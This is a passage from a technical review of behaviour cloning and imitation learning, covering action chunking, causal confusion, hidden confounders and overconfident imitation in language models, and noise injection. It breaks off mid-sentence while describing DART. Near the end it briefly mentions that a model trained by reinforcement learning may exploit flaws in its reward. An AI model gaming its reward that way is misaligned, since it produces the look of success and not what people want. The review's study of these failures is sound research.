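Engineers can also have the policy carry out several actions between one observation and the next. Nearly all current robot policies use this method, called action chunking. Zhang and colleagues worked out how long the chunks must be to stop errors from compounding.

The theorem applies to systems that settle down on their own. For example, a disturbance might shrink by a tenth at every step if left alone, while the learned policy wrongly triples it each time it reacts. A policy that reacts at every step then multiplies the disturbance by 2.7 each time, so it grows rapidly. A policy that reacts once and then carries out a fixed plan, or chunk, of 20 steps ends with 3 × 0.9²⁰, or about 36%, of the original disturbance. In this example, any chunk of at least 11 steps shrinks the disturbance overall. If the wrong reaction were ten times as strong, 33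 steps would be enough, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the reaction's strength.

The general result has the same form. The policies must respond smoothly to the state, and each chunk must come from a policy that would stabilise the learner's own model of the system, although that model may be wrong. If the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on T. The policy has to carry out the whole chunk, because if it predicts 20 actions and executes only the first, it still reacts at every step.

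Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. They gave the learner the full state and a deterministic expert, so no information was missing, but executing slightly longer chunks of actions still raised success sharply. On HalfCheetah, which is unstable without constant control, chunking ruined performance.

### Does chunking work by shortening the task?

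Many roboticists explain chunking more simply. A 1,000-step task done in chunks of ten requires only 100 decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. Two papers from August 2026 tested such explanations.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with delayed policies. Like an ordinary policy, a delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, but it bases that action on an observation from several steps earlier. They tested both on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on four tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best chunk length or delay for each.

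| | Ordinary policy | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90 the fixed delay beat chunking, so chunking's benefit there cannot come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues argue that old observations help because the robot had drifted less when they were made. They proved that for some smooth, deterministic systems an ordinary policy's error can grow as 2^T × ε. For chunks or delays of k steps, the upper bound is proportional to (k+1)^(T/k) × ε. With T = 100 and k = 50, the multiplier falls from about 10³⁰ to 2,601. However, the learner must be able to predict the demonstrator's action accurately from the old observation.

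On Libero-90, the old observations gave better predictions, and an observation ten steps old gave the best. For example, people opening a drawer tend to pause once they have hold of the handle. The current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, so a policy that receives only that image can't reliably predict whether to wait or pull. An image from before the pause contains more information about when to start pulling.

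A fixed delay did not match chunking on Robomimic. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from many earlier observations, and Lazzati and colleagues think this gives it the benefits of an ensemble, a group of models whose errors partly cancel. Drawing a new delay at random for each step, which uses all of those predictions, closed most of the gap. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays did at least as well as chunking. But delayed policies did worse than chunking at 50 to 60 actions per second. People correct their movements far less often than that, so consecutive actions belong together and a policy does better when it produces them as a group.

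Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) emphasize memory more in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Their policies received two frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between one and 15 of them. With human demonstrations, executing an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. Executing one action at a time worked best when the demonstrations came from a program whose actions depended only on what the policy could also observe. The researchers then added hidden waiting times and repeated alignment movements to the program for a task of screwing a leg into a table, and executing more actions at a time again worked better.

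They also gave the policies more memory. With 1,000 demonstrations from the modified program, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. When policies received enough frames, executing one action at a time was best or nearly best on every simulated task.

Compounding error still mattered when data was scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the simple program, executing four actions at a time beat executing one, but from 200 demonstrations on, the best number of actions to execute at a time changed little. Zeng and colleagues tested this only on the table-leg task. Scarce data may explain why Zhang and colleagues, who trained on 100 demonstrations or fewer, found that chunking helped on Tool Hang even with full information. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that the way the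 demonstrations were selected may be responsible. The Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs makes its recorded actions depend on how the run would end.

The two August papers differ on how much memory explains the benefit of chunking. Across the Libero-90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a demonstrator's actions depended on the past and how much chunking helped. But they used 50 demonstrations per task, which is in the range where Zeng and colleagues would expect compounding error to matter. Neither paper refutes the theorem by Zhang and colleagues. The theorem shows that chunking can prevent compounding error on stable systems, but it doesn't show that this is why chunking helps on most robots.

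### Which assumption each result drops

The favourable results and the lower bounds are compatible because each favourable result gives up an assumption behind the bound it seems to contradict.

| Bound on the error | Result that avoids it | Assumption dropped |
|---|---|---|
| T²ε | Foster and colleagues: horizon-free number of demonstrations | The error rate stays the same as the task gets longer |
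| T²ε | Spencer and colleagues: TCuε | The expert may never visit states the learner reaches |
| Exponential, stable systems | Zhang and colleagues: chunking | The policy reacts to the current state at every step |
| 2^T × ε, smooth systems | Lazzati and colleagues: chunking or delay | The policy acts on the current observation |
| Exponential, unstable systems | None of these | |

Realizability alone does not rule out exponential error growth, since the learner's model class may contain the smooth expert in those constructions. The guarantee by Foster and colleagues requires ρ to be small. With continuous actions, ρ can stay at 1 however close the copy is, unless the set of candidate policies is small enough for the learner to identify the expert exactly. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but the learner's errors there did not grow with the horizon, so copying can work even on a task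 the guarantee does not cover.

On unstable systems, none of these changes is enough. The learner needs something beyond the usual demonstrations, such as recordings made with noise added to the expert's actions.

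## How do imitators mistake effects for causes?

A held-out score measures how often a clone agrees with the expert, but not which parts of the picture it relies on. Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what caused it, as Pomerleau's dirt-road network did with the ditch. The ditch was a fixed part of the scene, but the problem is worse when the driving itself produces the cue, because the cue then changes as soon as the clone takes over.

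### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

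A's rule can look accurate when tested on the expert's states. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous picture. "Brake if the light is on" is then wrong on two of every 600 pictures, the one where braking starts and the one where it ends, which is an error rate of one in 300. But when the rule drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes and the light stays off.

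Network B performs better with less information because it has to rely on the pedestrian in the road. De Haan and colleagues treat this pattern, in which extra information makes the clone perform worse in use, as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

They describe the situation with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The state at each moment consists of separate factors, such as the pedestrian, the bend in the road and the light. Arrows run from some of these factors to the expert's action, and the expert ignores the others, which are called nuisance variables. Arrows also run from the previous state and action to every current factor. A pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there, and the earlier braking has switched on the light. The light and the braking therefore occur together in the recordings, although no arrow runs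 from the light to the driver's decision.

Behavior cloning estimates P(brake | light on), the probability that the driver brakes when the light happens to be on. If somebody switched the light on by hand, the relevant probability would be P(brake | do(light on)), and the light would not affect whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can predict the expert's response to every such intervention only if it has the correct causal graph.

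Recordings of an expert may not be enough to show which factors cause the expert's actions. A standard statistical test checks whether a factor still helps to predict the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The two real causes of the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Once the past was known, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, so the test would have ruled out the real causes too. In a system like this, the previous state and action completely determine the current state, so the current state adds no information once they are known.

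### More information, worse driving

To reproduce the brake-light problem deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the learner's input in MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The control networks saw the ordinary screen in the Atari games and received random noise in place of the previous action in the other two environments. Everything else was the same, including the demonstrations.

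All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. The control networks approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong they had a lower validation error than the control networks but played worse, so choosing a network by validation error would have meant choosing the worse player.

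The added input was artificial, but de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in which nobody had deliberately added a misleading cue. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 2.5 million frames of driving by the navigation system in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks received the view from the car and an overhead picture of nearby traffic. In one version, the overhead picture also showed the car's own recent path.

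| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Perplexity here is the average of −ln π(a|s), so a lower number means a closer match to the expert. The network with history matched the expert better but drove only about half as far before the game intervened. The collision counts varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 2.55 and 5.72, so they are weak evidence on their own. But Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with an overhead picture that always had north at the top, where adding history lowered the perplexity from 0.969 to 0.853 and cut the distance from 235.85 to 96.70.

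The training data also contained recoveries. Every 30 seconds, the researchers randomly disturbed the expert's steering or speed, and they kept the frames in which the expert corrected itself. Even with these examples, the network with history drove worse.

### Copycats and cars that stay put

The most common shortcut is to repeat the last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous action from its input, for instance by comparing two consecutive frames. In a recording of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green, a policy that repeats the previous action is right in every frame except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. If that policy drove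 the car, it would stay stopped after the light turned green.

Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from only its previous nine actions. They applied this test to clones that controlled six simulated robots and received two frames at a time. In all six cases the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and on Hopper the prediction error was eight times smaller. Clones that were more predictable compared with their expert tended to earn less reward, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

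Speed can act as the same kind of cue. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, gave their networks the car's speed because a single image does not show it. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. The networks learned to associate low speed with no throttle and had difficulty moving again after a stop. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

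As the training data grew from two to 100 hours of driving, more test drives failed because the car would not move. In most conditions, the best results came from only ten hours. The researchers blame a lack of variety, since further hours of ordinary driving mostly repeat what the data already contains. They also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as free road ahead. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to start.

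A policy can depend almost entirely on such a cue. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone policy on about 5.5 million frames of an expert flying through simulated forests. The policy's median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of 60 missions. One of its inputs was the last velocity command. When Lee replaced that input with the command from a different frame, the policy's output changed by a median of 0.85 metres per second. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. The expert's commands differed from one step to the next by only about 0.02 metres per second, so copying the last command alone would explain the low held-out error.

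Lee then withheld the last command, and the policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead. Removing one input does not help much if another carries the same information.

Ordinary driving recordings make it hard to tell whether a planner is merely extending the car's current motion, because the future in them depends so strongly on the recent past. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) therefore built a driving test that keeps the car's past the same but changes its destination. A planner that merely extends the current motion cannot do well on every destination.

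Some policies copy too little. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test on three simulated robot-arm tasks. Policies trained by ordinary regression copied more than the human demonstrators did, but the actions of diffusion policies depended on previous actions far less than the demonstrators' did. Giving the diffusion policies a long history still made them worse, so copying cannot be the only way history does harm.

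### Searching for the right causes

If an imitator has learned the wrong set of causes, one remedy is to try many sets and keep the best. With n factors there are 2ⁿ possible sets, too many to train a network for each, so De Haan and colleagues train a single network for all of them. For each training example, they draw a set at random, blank out every factor outside it and tell the network which factors remain. The finished network contains a policy for every set, including one that relies on the pedestrian and one that relies on the brake light.

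They choose among these policies in one of two ways. The first is to run a policy for a whole episode and record its total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each factor contributes to the reward, and the next trial favours sets of promising factors. The second is to find the states where the policies disagree most, such as one where a pedestrian is present but the brake light is off, and ask the expert what to do there.

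On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward and the targeted questions to the expert both identified the true causes. The search by reward took tens of episodes. To reach a similar score, DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, many more than the targeted questions required.

The Atari games were harder because an image does not come divided into factors. De Haan and colleagues used another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which they treated as the factors. Thirty factors allow about a billion sets, but the regression estimates only 30 weights. In Pong and UpNDown, the search by reward raised the score to that of a control network using the same compressed images. In Pong, the search kept the numbers that encoded the ball and paddles and discarded those that encoded the printed digit. Asking the expert questions did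 not help in any of the games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor stand-in for the score.

The method depends on separating the factors properly. Deliberately mixing the MountainCar inputs together lowered the score after reward trials from −137 to −145, and the score after expert queries from −140 to −165. Unlike plain behavior cloning, the method also needs either an expert who can answer questions or a safe place to let bad policies act.

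### Is it a causal mistake at all?

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis. In statistics, a confounder makes P(a|s) differ from P(a|do(s)), usually because it affects both s and a and nobody has recorded it. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, but the recordings contain both. Spencer and colleagues argue that behavior cloning would learn the expert's actual rule if it had unlimited data, demonstrations that cover every situation, and a model that can represent the rule.

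In one picture a minute, the driver starts to brake while the brake light is still off. To fit those pictures correctly, a network has to use the pedestrian. A network that fails to fit them has too little data or is misspecified, and its few errors occur where they do the most damage. When it fails to brake, the light stays off in the next picture, so it makes the same error again. Spencer and colleagues describe this as covariate shift driven by feedback between the learner's actions and its inputs.

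Part of the disagreement is over the word "causal". *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a problem in which the learner has all the inputs the expert had but is not told which of them caused the action. De Haan and colleagues count that as a causal question even when nothing is hidden from the learner. Spencer and colleagues reserve the term for hidden causes, but accept that a hidden confounder would cause failures that even unlimited data could not fix.

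The two readings also differ on what an engineer should do next. On the causal reading, the engineer should find the misleading input and stop the policy from using it. On the other reading, the input can stay, and the engineer should collect data that covers more situations, use a better model or give more weight to the recorded situations that the learner will meet. Removing an input makes the policy worse if it needs that input for something else, as a driver needs to know how fast the car is going.

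The evidence is mixed. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different models. Their clones scored −107.8 on MountainCar, compared with the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, compared with 3,554. But those scores are for the common benchmarks, where de Haan and colleagues had also found that cloning approaches the expert when no previous action is added. Some of de Haan and colleagues' networks with the previous action caught up once they had enough demonstrations, which is stronger evidence because Spencer and colleagues would predict it.

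The argument by Spencer and colleagues requires full coverage and a good enough model as well as a lot of data. The inertia problem grew with the amount of data, which seems to count against this argument, but the additional hours did little to widen the range of situations. If the brake light came on in the same picture where braking began, the recordings would never show one without the other, and no amount of ordinary driving would help. Both sides would then want new information, either from an expert or from letting the policy drive.

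In November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues reopened the dispute in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They write that Spencer and colleagues "denied" causal confusion, and they describe a case in which they say no amount of data removes the shortcut. In that case, a large robot model stays fixed while a small add-on module learns to correct it from moments when a human takes over. The module is trained to predict the human's action minus the model's action. If the module also receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and then has to learn the human's whole action from a handful of examples.

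In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the add-on module raised success from 57.5% to 95%. Feeding it the model's action reduced success to 40%, below what the model achieved alone. But Guo and colleagues prove only that the module with this input has the same learning problem as plain behavior cloning. Given enough takeovers and a capable network, plain cloning could learn the human's actions well. The module fails because it is small and has few examples, which is close to what Spencer and colleagues had already said.

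### Memories that fail on the robot's own runs

Some tasks require history, so it cannot always be removed. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot that enters the code 1112134 on a keypad whose buttons change places in every run. After a 1, the next digit may be 1, 2 or 3, depending on how far the robot has got. A policy that received several past images entered 56% of the digits correctly.

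Mark and colleagues then tried to fix this by training the encoder, the part of the network that processes images, to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed so far, which is exactly the information the policy lacks. The encoder's predictions improved on expert runs it had not seen. But on the robot's own runs, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, where guessing among the seven possible counts would give about 14%. The share of correct digits dropped from 56% to 19%.

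Mark and colleagues trace the drop to a lack of corrective behaviour in the training data. Expert runs resemble each other, so an encoder may be able to infer the count from incidental details, such as how the arm moved over the last few seconds. When a robot hesitates or misses a button, its history no longer resembles any in the training data, and these details lead the encoder to the wrong count. Training the encoder harder on expert runs only strengthens its reliance on them. Mark and colleagues did not add corrective demonstrations to the keypad data, which would have tested this explanation directly.

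A result from a real robot supports them less directly. The robot had to replace one mug in a coffee machine with another. With 200 demonstrations, a policy that received plain history succeeded in 5% of trials. More demonstrations made it worse at first, but with enough data it matched their own method, which had reached 60% with the first 200. This result also fits the view that the problem comes from limited data.

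On the keypad, Mark and colleagues measured how well they could read the count from the policy's internal features. Their readings were worse on the policy's own runs than on expert runs, but longer action chunks narrowed the gap, from a factor of 7.2 when the policy had learned to predict ten actions at a time to 2.9 when it had learned to predict 50. Shorter chunks also badly hurt the policy's performance, but made little difference to a policy that was told the count.

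A policy trained to predict 50 actions still did much better than one trained to predict ten when both carried out only ten before looking again. Part of the benefit must therefore arise during training, perhaps because incidental details do little to help predict actions far ahead. Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this effect because it applies only when the robot carries out the whole chunk of predicted actions.

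A method called Big Picture Policies (BPP) gives the policy the current image and a few key images from the past. To choose the key images, a separate model that can answer questions about pictures checks the camera once a second for an event that matters to the task, such as a drawer opening. Suppose a robot has to put two spoons of sugar in a cup of coffee and misses the spoon three times. Its full history looks nothing like the expert's, but its key images still show only the moments when sugar went into the cup. The policy therefore receives inputs much closer to those it was trained on, without any new demonstrations.

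On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, BPP scored 53.6% on average, counting partial progress on one of them. The method by Torne and colleagues, which trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, scored 31.8%. A policy with only the current image scored 14.4%, and one with plain history scored 12.8%. Most of BPP's remaining failures came from gaps in the demonstrations. In one task the robot had to search six drawers for keys, and it sometimes dropped the keys inside a drawer, which never happened in the demonstrations.

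## What if the expert knew something the learner cannot see?

In the brake-light example, the pedestrian appeared in the pictures, so a learner could in principle have found the real reason for braking. But silent recordings leave out the passenger's instruction to turn off at a junction. The instruction is a hidden confounder, an unseen factor that affects both the expert's choice and whether that choice turns out well. Sometimes the learner just lacks a sensor. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the expert can sense which way the robot's body is pointing but the imitator cannot. In both cases, more recordings of the same kind would leave out the same fact.

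### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both are correct as predictions about the expert. If the expert opens box 2, anyone watching can conclude that the prize was in box 2.

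Now suppose the model acts in the expert's place, without information about where the prize is. It picks a box at random, say box 2, then predicts the contents just as it did for the expert, giving a probability of 1 that the prize is there. The correct probability is still one half, because a random pick is unrelated to the prize's location. If the model had picked box 1, it would have given that box a probability of 1 instead. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, and training on more recordings of the expert would not correct it.

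### Learning from effects, not from choices

The wrong calculation and the right one differ by a single term. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happened next. Conditioning on an action means treating it as a clue to the hidden fact:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening means treating the action as something imposed from outside, which removes the middle term:

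P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle term is the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. It belongs in the formula when the expert chose a, because the expert knew θ. A learner that chose a without knowing θ gains no information about θ from its own choice, but it can learn from the result. Similarly, someone who sees a colleague leave with an umbrella can infer that the colleague has read a forecast of rain. Someone who grabs an umbrella at random learns nothing about the weather until they step outside.

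Ortega and colleagues also analyze a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely from any other arm as from the best one, so the odds that arm 3 is best, rather than any given other arm, should fall to a third of what they were. But a learner that conditions on its own pull treats that pull as the expert's choice, which would be six times as likely if arm 3 were best. The two factors multiply to 6 × 1/3 = 2, so the learner doubles the odds after a loss.

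| Probability that arm 3 is best | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 20% | 20% |
| After one losing pull | 33% | 8% |
| After ten losing pulls in a row | 99.6% | 0.0004% |

Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of learner three times, with 20 pulls each time. Two of the three conditioning learners settled on a wrong arm, and one of them pulled the same arm 19 times and got five payouts. All three intervening learners tried several arms and pulled the best one in at least four of the last five rounds.

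A more reliable expert makes the delusion worse. If the expert pulled the best arm 99% of the time, the learner's own pull would multiply its estimated odds that the arm was best by 396 instead of six, and a loss would only reduce that factor to 132. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, simulated the five-arm problem with many combinations of expert reliability and feedback noise. In some of them, plain cloning kept repeating its first random choice and was right only one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls. Cloning matched the expert over a wider range of noise levels when the expert made more mistakes.

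### Stating facts like someone who checked

Leo Gao applied the argument to text in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an essay from the time of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Writers know things that their text does not mention. If s is the text so far, x the missing fact and a the next passage, a model that copies writers produces a with probability

P(a | s) = Σ P(x | s) P(a | s, x), summed over every possible x

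Sampling from this formula gives the same result as guessing x and then writing as somebody who knew x would write.

Suppose a model is writing an encyclopedia entry on a minor painter, and it gives three possible birth years probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Encyclopedia authors look up the year and state it without hedging, so a model that imitates them samples one of the three years according to those probabilities and states it just as confidently. If the probabilities are accurate, the year will be right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. Even if the model's next-word probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so that years it gives 30% turn out right 30% of the time, the finished sentence is much more confident than the model's information justifies.

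Self-delusion can make this worse. Once the guessed year is in the text, an ordinary language model uses it as if a well-informed author had written it, for example to work out how old the painter was at a first exhibition. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should condition on the user's words but treat its own words as interventions. They expect this distinction to matter most when the rest of the text contains little information about the hidden fact.

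Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a related effect in Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then let it answer again, sometimes with advice. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid its first answer, but in only 13.1% when they showed it. Some of that gap is chance, because a model that samples its answers may produce a different one when its first is hidden. But showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer, which contained no new information about the city.

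Gao's argument also applies to how often a model asks for help. People rarely ask about common sense, so a model that imitates them but has less common sense also rarely asks, and guesses instead. A model that knows more than its demonstrator asks questions it doesn't need to. The same mismatch can arise without any hidden facts. A model that imitates someone good at mental arithmetic will seldom use a calculator, even if the model is bad at arithmetic.

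### Caution that leaves no trace

Careful people are often confident because they have checked. A pharmacist might look up two drugs and then write to a patient that they are safe to take together. If the training data contains only the message, a model trained on it learns to reassure patients without checking. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from driving. Drivers who have heard a forecast of ice slow down. A car that imitates them without hearing the forecast could infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

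In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when checking disappears from the training text. They gave 100 mathematics problems to a reasoning model with seven billion parameters and counted how often its answers used any of ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". Its answers contained an average of 182.5 of these words when it worked alone, but only 8.8 when it could see a full solution.

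The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. Before this training, it scored 54.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Its score fell to 51.0% after training on answers written without the solution, and to 20.2% after training on answers written with the solution in view, which taught it to write as if it could see a solution.

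The answers written with the solution in view were also about six times shorter, so missing doubt may not explain the whole drop. When Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words directly during reinforcement learning, performance also fell, though by less, and the answers again became shorter. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes similar training on correct answers without expressions of doubt. Scores on the same competition fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another, but the competition has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to two and four problems. The harm also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues point to a chemistry dataset with only six types of question, where learning from an informed teacher made answers shorter and more accurate.

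Hiding information from the demonstrator is one way to get the checking into the record. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people steer a robot arm to put pegs into matching holes. Some demonstrators saw the hole, while others saw video in which software had masked its shape, so they had to search for the right fit. The recordings kept the unmasked images for the learner.

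After training on two peg shapes, the robot that had copied ordinary demonstrators inserted two unfamiliar shapes in 20% and 17% of attempts, while the robot that had copied blindfolded demonstrators succeeded in 100% and 96%. When the demonstrators' images had moderate noise added instead of a mask, the robot's success rates were 96% and 79%. Most of the benefit disappeared when there was so much noise that the demonstrators themselves failed 42% of the time.

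In a maze game, players who could see only their immediate surroundings took 51.6 steps on average, compared with 28.6 for players who saw the whole maze. Policies that copied the restricted players did better in new mazes than policies that copied the others. Training on more than twice as many demonstrations from players with the full view did not produce the same improvement. The method requires a suitable way to restrict what the demonstrator sees in each task, and the learner needs memory to reproduce a search.

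### What the remedies require

More context can remove the problem if it reveals the hidden fact. If the boxes had windows, the learner could see the prize before choosing, and conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. The clue must be available before the learner acts, both in the recordings and when the learner is put to use. Gao objects that nobody can list everything a writer knew, and that when a fact is missing, the model outputs a guess with no sign that anything is missing.

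Adding history can even hurt performance. Swamy and colleagues trained policies to run at a target speed that only the expert could see, while the learner could tell only whether it was above or below the target. Five steps of history should have helped the learner work out the speed, but plain cloning performed much worse with them. DAgger's performance did not drop sharply.

DAgger helps because it puts the learner's own choices in the training data. If the learner opens box 2 at random and the expert says which box was right, the answer is box 1 half the time, so the learner is trained not to treat its own pick as evidence. Swamy and colleagues proved that learners trained on their own runs can eventually match the expert's average reward if the history eventually reveals enough about the hidden fact, early mistakes are recoverable, and the learner can represent a suitable policy. The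 first condition fails with two boxes and one try. The learner no longer treats its pick as evidence, but it still finds the prize only half the time.

An informed expert's corrections also don't teach the learner to look for information, since an expert who knows where the prize is has no reason to look. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when a teacher that could see the solution scored a student model's own answers word by word, and the student's AIME score fell by about 40%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews possible fixes, such as showing the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of the solution, or ignoring the teacher wherever its predictions differ too much from the student's.

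A teacher that has seen the solution may still not be good at repairing mistakes. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested models on partial solutions that already contained an error. When such a teacher chose the continuation, success rose from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but did not reliably improve for models with four or eight billion.

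When no expert is available to answer questions, the learner can explore. Vuorio and colleagues use exploration to learn how the hidden fact changes the environment's responses, as ice changes how a car brakes. This requires that the fact stay fixed during each run and show up in those responses, and that exploring be safe. Reinforcement learning can also penalise false confidence, because overconfident guesses earn less reward. Gao warns that the reward must measure what people want, since the model may otherwise learn to exploit the reward's flaws.

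*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a method that removes some confounding using recordings alone. In the paper's example, airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the data leaves out. Changes in operating costs, which the staff don't know about at the time, also affect the final prices. A learner may mistake the effect of those costs for part of the staff's pricing rule. If today's cost changes are unrelated to those of more than k days ago, history from before then can help predict today's situation without being affected by today's cost changes. The method fits the learner's policy to such predictions.

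The method works only if the noise is added to the expert's action and dies out within a known number of steps. In a simulation of ticket pricing, it came closest to the expert, while plain cloning did little better than chance. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the method lost most of its advantage over one that ignored the staff's private knowledge, because history that old revealed little about current demand. The learned policy also still uses past actions to infer what the expert knew. When the policy runs on its own, those actions are its own, so it can still make the prize-or-frog mistake of treating them as evidence of the expert's knowledge.

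In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning to adapt from recordings alone an open problem. If a learner picks box 2 where the recorded expert picked box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. A recording where the expert picked box 2 does not help, because the prize was in a different place that day. Vuorio and colleagues later proved that recordings can be enough if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, the hidden fact stays fixed within each one, and every action occurs in every state again and again. The two-box recordings cannot meet the last condition, because the expert never opens the box with the frog.

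## Does adding noise to demonstrations teach recovery?

A careful driver rarely leaves the middle of the road, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of steering back to it. Suppose a computer between the steering wheel and the front wheels turns the front wheels three degrees to the right while the driver holds the steering wheel straight. The car starts to drift, and the driver notices and steers left. The computer stores the camera image from the drifting car together with the driver's turn to the left.

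The recording must contain the steering angle the driver chose, without the three degrees the computer added. Otherwise the learner would copy the disturbance along with the recovery. Roboticists call this method noise injection. Pomerleau objected to having ALVINN's driver swerve on purpose, partly because learning would have to be switched off during each swerve. Noise injection avoids that problem because the driver's own commands are always correct.

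### How DART sets the noise

If the disturbances are too small, the recordings barely differ from ordinary ones. If they are too large, the expert spends the time escaping from situations the learner would never reach. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, proposed matching the noise to the errors that the finished robot will make. Nobody can measure those errors before training, and training needs the data, so DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) works in rounds:

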